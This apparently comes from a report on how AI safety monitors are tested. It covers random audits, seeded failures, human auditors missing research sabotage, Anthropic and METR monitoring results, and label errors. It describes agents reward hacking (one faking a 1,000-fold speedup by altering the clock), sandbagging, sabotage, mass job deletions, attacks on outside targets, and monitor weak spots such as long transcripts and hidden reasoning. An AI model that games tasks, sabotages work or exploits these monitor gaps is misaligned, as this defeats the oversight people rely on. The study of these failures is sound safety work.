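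The bias can also go the other way if employees don't report failures they know the monitor has flagged. The overlap will then be too small, and the estimate will include misses that don't exist. If reviewers can recognise both blatant and subtle failures, a random audit avoids both errors because it gives each kind of failure the same chance of review.

GovAI also found that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag seeded failures but not how many of those transcripts reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a transcript that a monitor flagged, so GovAI recommends that companies publish the share that reaches human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the fraction of all outputs that they monitor.

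### When people label only the flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has one of the larger sets of human labels for testing monitors, and all of them are for outputs that another monitor had already flagged. The researchers attacked four language models to make them produce harmful text, then ran a monitor called StrongREJECT on the responses. People labeled 6,642 of the responses that it flagged and found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper's text gives the harmful share as 78% and the harmless share as 22%, apparently the wrong way round.)

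StrongREJECT's precision on these outputs was therefore about 22%, so a study that counted every flag as a successful attack would greatly overstate how often the attacks succeeded. The researchers corrected the results by multiplying each attack's success rate by the monitor's precision. After this correction, the attack that had looked most successful in one comparison became the least successful.

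This correction removes false alarms, but it can't add the harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labeled the responses it passed. If StrongREJECT missed more harmful responses from one attack than from another, the corrected ranking could still be wrong.

The selection also affects the paper's main finding, that four other monitors did little better than guessing on these outputs. StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged all the harmless responses in the test, so they probably looked more harmful than most. The test mostly left out plain refusals, which almost any monitor would correctly pass. The four monitors would probably raise fewer false alarms on a representative set of responses. Their catch rates are also uncertain, because the only harmful responses in the test were ones StrongREJECT could detect. The finding is good evidence that these monitors perform poorly on borderline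 cases, but it doesn't show how well they perform overall.

The researchers labeled only flagged responses because most attack attempts fail, and reading thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. If they had read a random sample of 300 unflagged responses and found none harmful, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of unflagged responses were harmful. That would be enough for many purposes, but one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so a 1% rate could mean about 100 harmful responses when an attacker may need only one.

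The labels can be used to judge whether a second monitor could replace a random audit. When all the other monitors got a response wrong, the remaining one was also much less accurate than usual. On some kinds of request, the monitors agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. If two monitors make the same mistakes, a capture-recapture estimate based on them will undercount missed failures.

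### When reviewers can't recognise a failure

A random audit counts only the failures that its reviewers recognise. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people recognise very subtle failures. A researcher ran ten AI safety experiments honestly, then repeated some of them while trying to reach a false conclusion undetected, which produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones. The 25 auditors knew that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They had 90 minutes of working time per record and could use AI tools, rerun the code and do further experiments with unlimited computing power.

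Over 104 audits, their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than guessing. At one threshold, they flagged 51% of sabotaged records and 31% of honest ones. If reviewers had those rates in the worked audit, they would flag about 62 of the 200 unflagged outputs whether the sample contained two failures or none. In principle, a company that knew both rates could correct for them. If reviewers flag a share $o$ of the sample, and their catch rate and false-alarm rate are $d$ and $g$, the real share of failures is

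$$m = \frac{o-g}{d-g}$$

With $d$ at 51% and $g$ at 31%, measuring a failure rate of 1% with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 215,000 audits of 90 minutes each.

Reviewers can avoid most false alarms by counting a failure only when they can point to a specific flaw that others confirm, but they will then overlook more failures. The sabotaged records contained 33 acts of sabotage, such as choosing a weak training method that hid a real effect. On average, an auditor fully identified an act of sabotage 17% of the time. If reviewers in the worked audit recognised half of the failures they read, the 2 they found would imply 190 misses, and the estimated catch rate would fall from 81% to 68%. If they recognised only 17%, the estimated catch rate would fall to 42%.

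Giving each record to several reviewers helps less than one might expect. Auditors completely missed the sabotage in 74% of the cases where they could have found it. Each act of sabotage had between three and six auditors. If all the acts had been equally hard to find and the auditors had worked independently, about a quarter of the acts would have been missed by everyone, but 16 of the 33 were. Some acts were much harder to find than others, which is also what biases capture-recapture. Agreement among several reviewers that a record is clean is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

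AI reviewers may do better than human auditors. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the acts of sabotage and had an AUROC of 0.73 without being able to run experiments, but the sample was too small to be sure that it outperformed the humans. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fully identified two acts that no person had found even in part, so people and AI reviewers together should miss less than people alone.

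These results are for deliberate sabotage by one skilled researcher who already knew what the honest experiments had found. Most failures in ordinary use are probably much easier to recognise. For instance, a reviewer can usually find out in minutes whether a deleted software test was really converted. Random audits should therefore give usable counts of common failures that are clear once someone reads the transcript closely. A clean audit is weak evidence that there was no expert sabotage. A company that publishes an audit should also report what share of known failures its reviewers recognise, which it can measure only by giving them cases where someone already knows the answer.

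## Whether purpose-built hard cases stand in for real ones

For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the random audit described above takes about 1.4 million reviews. Testers who plant the failures themselves need about 180 cases for the same precision, because they know where every failure is and can count the ones the monitor misses.

Seeding also supplies failures that nobody has yet found in use. An OpenAI employee wrote in a forum post, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, that the company had detected no real sabotage, scheming or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that many of OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts came from deliberate internal tests. But a seeded test is a good substitute for an audit only if the monitor catches planted failures about as often as real ones.

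### Anthropic's seeded and real cases

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview allows a rough comparison. It gives results for two versions of a monitor that checks the company's own agents. The later version reasons before giving a verdict.

| Cases | Earlier version flagged | Later version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
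| Transcripts that staff made in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real transcripts showing recklessness or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version did better on the synthetic transcripts but caught one fewer of the real ones. A difference of one case could easily be chance. The 95% interval for 5 out of 7 is 29% to 96%, so the gap between synthetic and real cases could be large or nonexistent. The later version also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic, so some of its improvement on synthetic cases may come from flagging more overall.

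The results also depended heavily on who wrote the attacks. A METR staff member spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system. The later version caught 14 of 15 attacks that models wrote during this exercise, but almost none that used the best strategy a human found. A search that continues until the monitor fails can show whether a weakness exists, but it doesn't measure what share of real failures would exploit it.

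Short test transcripts can make a monitor look better too. On a set of 20 difficult transcripts, the later version's catch rate was 87%, but it fell to 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of ordinary work in front of each one. Real agent transcripts can be much longer than that.

### From a flag to a human reviewer

In Anthropic's system, a second stage discards 95% of the flags before a researcher sees them, and about 30 summaries a week get through. To test this stage, Anthropic mixed the five staff-made transcripts into a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. Anthropic did not repeat the test when it later changed the filters.

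The second stage dropped two real incidents that the first stage had flagged. In both, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the second stage dropped them because it concentrates on behaviour that could lead to the most serious risks. The system did alert researchers to several of the most important dangerous actions, and to some dishonesty that nobody had noticed. But a test of only scheming agents would not have revealed that the filters can discard accidental mass deletions.

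Besides the time that detection takes, GovAI wants companies to publish figures for each stage of review, and these can be multiplied together. Let $m$ be the share of failures that a monitor reads, $c$ the share of those that it flags, $s$ the share of flagged failures that reach a reviewer and $r$ the share of those that the reviewer escalates. The share of all failures that lead to action is

$$m \times c \times s \times r$$

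With rates of 90%, 95%, 80% and 90%, this comes to 62%, although the monitor's own catch rate is 95%.

Coverage can be the weakest part of monitoring. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in traffic that the monitor sampled at a rate of 0.2%. In another case, unmonitored agents deleted many jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic has since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

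### Prompted and natural misbehaviour

GovAI also recommends that seeded attacks resemble those a misaligned model might make, since the other figures mean little if they don't. METR's *MALT* (2025), the transcripts that Hall and Thompson retested with newer models, includes 103 runs in which agents exploited or ignored a task's constraints without being prompted to. In another 1,505 runs, METR had told the agents to misbehave, mostly by sandbagging.

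At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking, which occurred naturally, and 78% of the sandbagging, which was nearly all prompted. Because the behaviours differ, this gap doesn't show that prompted cases are harder to catch. METR could not compare natural and prompted cases of the same behaviour because its attempts to prompt reward hacking mostly failed and it found no natural examples of severe sandbagging.

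Some features of the prompted runs are clearly artificial. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that they were "supposed to" sabotage the task, so METR had another model change this to "I want to sabotage this task". It put every run through the same editing so that monitors couldn't use traces of editing as a clue. Hiding the reasoning made monitors noticeably worse at catching sandbagging but not at catching reward hacking. They may have been relying on stated intentions that a real saboteur would not write down. Prompted agents can also be unsophisticated. In its pilot with side tasks, *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR expected that more effort to draw out the agents' abilities would produce more complex strategies.

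The natural runs are also biased, because METR found them through unusual scores, automated classification and searches for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and may have missed the subtlest cases. Monitors still missed some of the blatant cases it found. One agent, asked to speed up a program, altered the clock so that the program seemed to run 1,000 times faster. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

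A fair comparison would use natural and prompted versions of the same behaviour on similar tasks. If a monitor caught 90% of one version and 80% of the other, testers would need about 200 cases of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 60 of each if the gap were 20 points.

Some severe natural cases are now known. The blog post on Anthropic's August report describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 times in July 2026. In 10 runs, agents took actions against real targets on the internet. The institute had switched off the usual safeguards and given the agents internet access, so these runs aren't typical of ordinary use, but the agents attacked outsiders on their own.

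Finding such cases is difficult even for the company that holds the records. Anthropic's first search for similar incidents in its own evaluations missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, and it then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Common failures are easier to collect. Zhang used real coding sessions partly because there is no test for the agents to recognise.

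### Why deception is hard to label

Seeding test cases with known failures has the advantage that the testers know the right answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that testers often don't know it when the failure is deception. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome, so labeling a transcript as deceptive requires knowing what the model believed and wanted.

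The same behaviour can come from a plan or from a habit. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded bias against some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have just learned to write that way. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changed as it would if the model were following a plan.

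Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is lying or writing fiction. In a scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, a secret service agent has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer and described the agent's posture and gaze, as a story would. MASK would count this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Google's models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, all but one found most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made the models more likely to judge the prompts implausible.

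A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, getting Gemini to say otherwise was very hard. In the MASK scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing nearly always worked. If Gemini believed that it was Qwen, its answer was a mistake rather than a lie, and a monitor would have been right to let it pass.

Real cases are also hard to label, because a natural setting allows more innocent explanations for what the model did. Testers can label a transcript from the model's written reasoning when the model states its intention there. But then every deceptive case in the test contains a stated intention, and testers can't learn whether the monitor would catch deception without one.

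These difficulties matter less for failures that testers can define by what the agent did. If an agent deletes a test and reports that it converted the test, the report is false whatever the agent intended. Smith and colleagues suggest that defining failures by observable behaviour may be easier, although it would not show whether a monitor can detect strategic deception.

### Label errors in hard sets

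Testers often look for hard cases among those that an existing monitor got wrong. Such a set is unfair to that monitor, as the example of Monitor A's and Monitor B's misses showed, and it also collects labeling mistakes.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases have the wrong label, and a monitor gives the true answer 95% of the time. On the 980 correctly labeled cases, it makes 49 mistakes. On the 20 mislabeled ones, it gives the true answer 19 times, and the testers count each of these as an error. Of its 68 apparent errors, 19, or 28%, are errors in the labels. In general, if a share $m$ of the labels are wrong and the monitor's true accuracy is $a$, the share is

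$$\frac{ma}{ma+(1-m)(1-a)}$$

The problem grows as monitors improve:

| True accuracy | Apparent errors in 1,000 cases | Share that are label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 164 | 10% |
| 95% | 68 | 28% |
| 99% | 30 | 67% |

A perfect monitor would score only 72% on the 68 cases, because the other 28% are mislabeled. Selecting cases that two monitors both appear to get wrong makes the set less dependent on either monitor, but it can increase the share of bad labels. If both monitors are 95% accurate and make independent mistakes, 88% of the selected cases are mislabeled. Real monitors share many mistakes, which would bring the figure closer to 28%. The calculation also assumes that a monitor is as accurate on mislabeled cases as on others. If mislabeled cases are harder and the monitor gets only 70% of them right, the share with one monitor falls from 28% to 22%.

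Rechecking the 68 cases would find 19 of the 20 wrong labels with far less work than rechecking all 1,000. This slightly favours the monitor that picked out those cases, because its score would rise by 19 cases and an equally accurate rival's by about 17.

Wrong labels among innocent cases also distort a monitor's false-alarm rate. *MALT* contains 1,014 runs that people had confirmed as innocent and 8,229 that METR presumed innocent but had not reviewed. METR estimates that 6% of the unreviewed labels are wrong, or about 490 runs. A perfect monitor would flag all of these and appear to have a 6% false-alarm rate, above the 5% that METR says it could handle. METR avoided the problem by testing monitors only on runs that people had reviewed.

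### Contested cases that tests leave out

Yang and colleagues required both experts to agree on specification gaming. Rules like this reduce label errors but leave out most contested cases. Other tests leave out the middle of a scale. Hu's test uses ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, and drops every statement that people rated 3 out of 5 for toxicity. In its main results, METR compares runs that show the behaviour in question with entirely innocent ones. It leaves out runs with some other questionable behaviour, such as writing known answers into the code, and tested those separately as a harder version of the problem.

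On the fourth view, leaving out contested cases is better than marking them right or wrong. But a monitor in use still has to either flag them or let them through. Suppose 10,000 sessions contain 200 failures, 9,500 innocent cases and 300 contested ones, and two monitors each have a 90% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. If one flags 10% of the contested cases and the other flags 90%, reviewers will receive 685 transcripts from the first and 925 from the second. A benchmark without contested cases would give both monitors the same scores. Testers could leave those cases out of the catch rate and separately report how often each monitor flags them.

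Whether a case is contested may depend on a choice the testers hardly notice. One of Anthropic's monitors caught only 72% of a set of synthetic reasoning texts, partly because it sometimes did not flag agents that considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic wanted it to flag some of these agents, but another company might think they behaved well.

### Innocent cases that look guilty

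A monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only hard failures, and Hu's benchmark shows how close a real model can come to flagging everything. The benchmark has roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The last column of the table below gives Peirce's measure.

| Model | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.5% | 27.2% | 65 |
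| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.3% | 84.8% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91.3% | 18.6% | 73 |
| Mistral-7B | 89.8% | 40.3% | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.9% | 15.1% | 59 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.9% | 9.8% | 36 |

Llama would rank second on the harmful items alone, a fifth of a point behind Gemma, but it comes last by a wide margin when the harmless items are included.

But adding easy innocent cases isn't enough. Hu found that even the more balanced models raised more false alarms on XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, than on ToxiChat, a set of dialogues. An agent's legitimate work also includes many actions that look suspicious. In a forum comment, monika j, who is developing a monitoring benchmark, argued that honest agents in a test should change firewall settings where their task requires it. A "sanitized" set of innocent runs would lead testers to set the threshold too low, so the monitor would flag much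 of what agents do in real use.

If testers give subtle failures extra weight, they should treat innocent cases in the same way. Suppose Monitor F flags almost anything that touches sensitive files, and 5% of innocent sessions do so for good reason. Compare it with Monitor B, whose false-alarm rates here are also invented:

| | Monitor F | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, blatant failures | 99% | 90% |
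| Catch rate, subtle failures | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate, quiet sessions | 1% | 2% |
| False-alarm rate, suspicious-looking sessions | 90% | 20% |

If the two kinds of failure are weighted equally, F's catch rate is 94.5% and B's is 80%. If innocent sessions count in their natural proportions, the false-alarm rates are about 5.5% for F and 2.9% for B, so F leads on Peirce's measure (catch rate minus false-alarm rate) by 89 points to 77. If the two kinds of innocent session are also weighted equally, the false-alarm rates rise to 45.5% for F and 11% for B, and B leads by 69 points to 49.

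F flags 90% of subtle failures and 90% of suspicious-looking innocent sessions, so its flags don't help distinguish the two. Equal weighting makes this weakness visible in the total, but it doesn't show that B is the better purchase. A company whose agents rarely touch sensitive files might accept F's false alarms. The choice depends on real frequencies and costs, as in the expected-loss formula.

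### What a hard-weighted score encourages

Equal weighting can reward a developer for making a monitor worse in use. Suppose the developer of Monitor B changes it so that, on the opening example's test set, its catch rate rises from 70% to 80% on subtle failures but falls from 90% to 81% on blatant ones. Its equal-weight score rises from 80% to 80.5%, but it catches 10 more subtle failures and 81 fewer blatant ones, so its total catches fall from 880 to 809. The change is worthwhile only if a subtle failure does more than about eight times as much harm as a blatant one.

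Developers do sometimes make such trades, at least unintentionally, as with the filters that dropped Mythos Preview's mass deletions. When a score gives too little weight to false alarms, auditors can learn to manufacture alarming findings, as Rosu and Wang's did.

Training also tends to fit a monitor to a particular test. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained the same kind of guard model on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The figures are F1 scores for harmful prompts:

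| Trained on | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

On each test, the version trained on the matching dataset did best, by 6 to 15 points. Some of that advantage may come from learning each dataset's boundary between safe and unsafe, which would not help a company that uses a different boundary.

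None of these experiments trained a monitor on a score weighted toward hard failures, so the effects of such training are partly conjecture. More than a quarter of the labels in the 68-case hard set above are wrong, and a monitor trained on it would probably learn some of the mistakes. If buyers chose monitors by a published hard-weighted score, developers would probably concentrate on the kinds of seeded failure in that test and neglect blatant failures and other kinds of subtle ones.

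Testers can make this less rewarding by keeping some cases private. METR withheld 3,740 of *MALT*'s 10,919 runs, partly for this purpose. Requiring a minimum catch rate on blatant failures would also help. A minimum of 85% would have disqualified the altered version of Monitor B.
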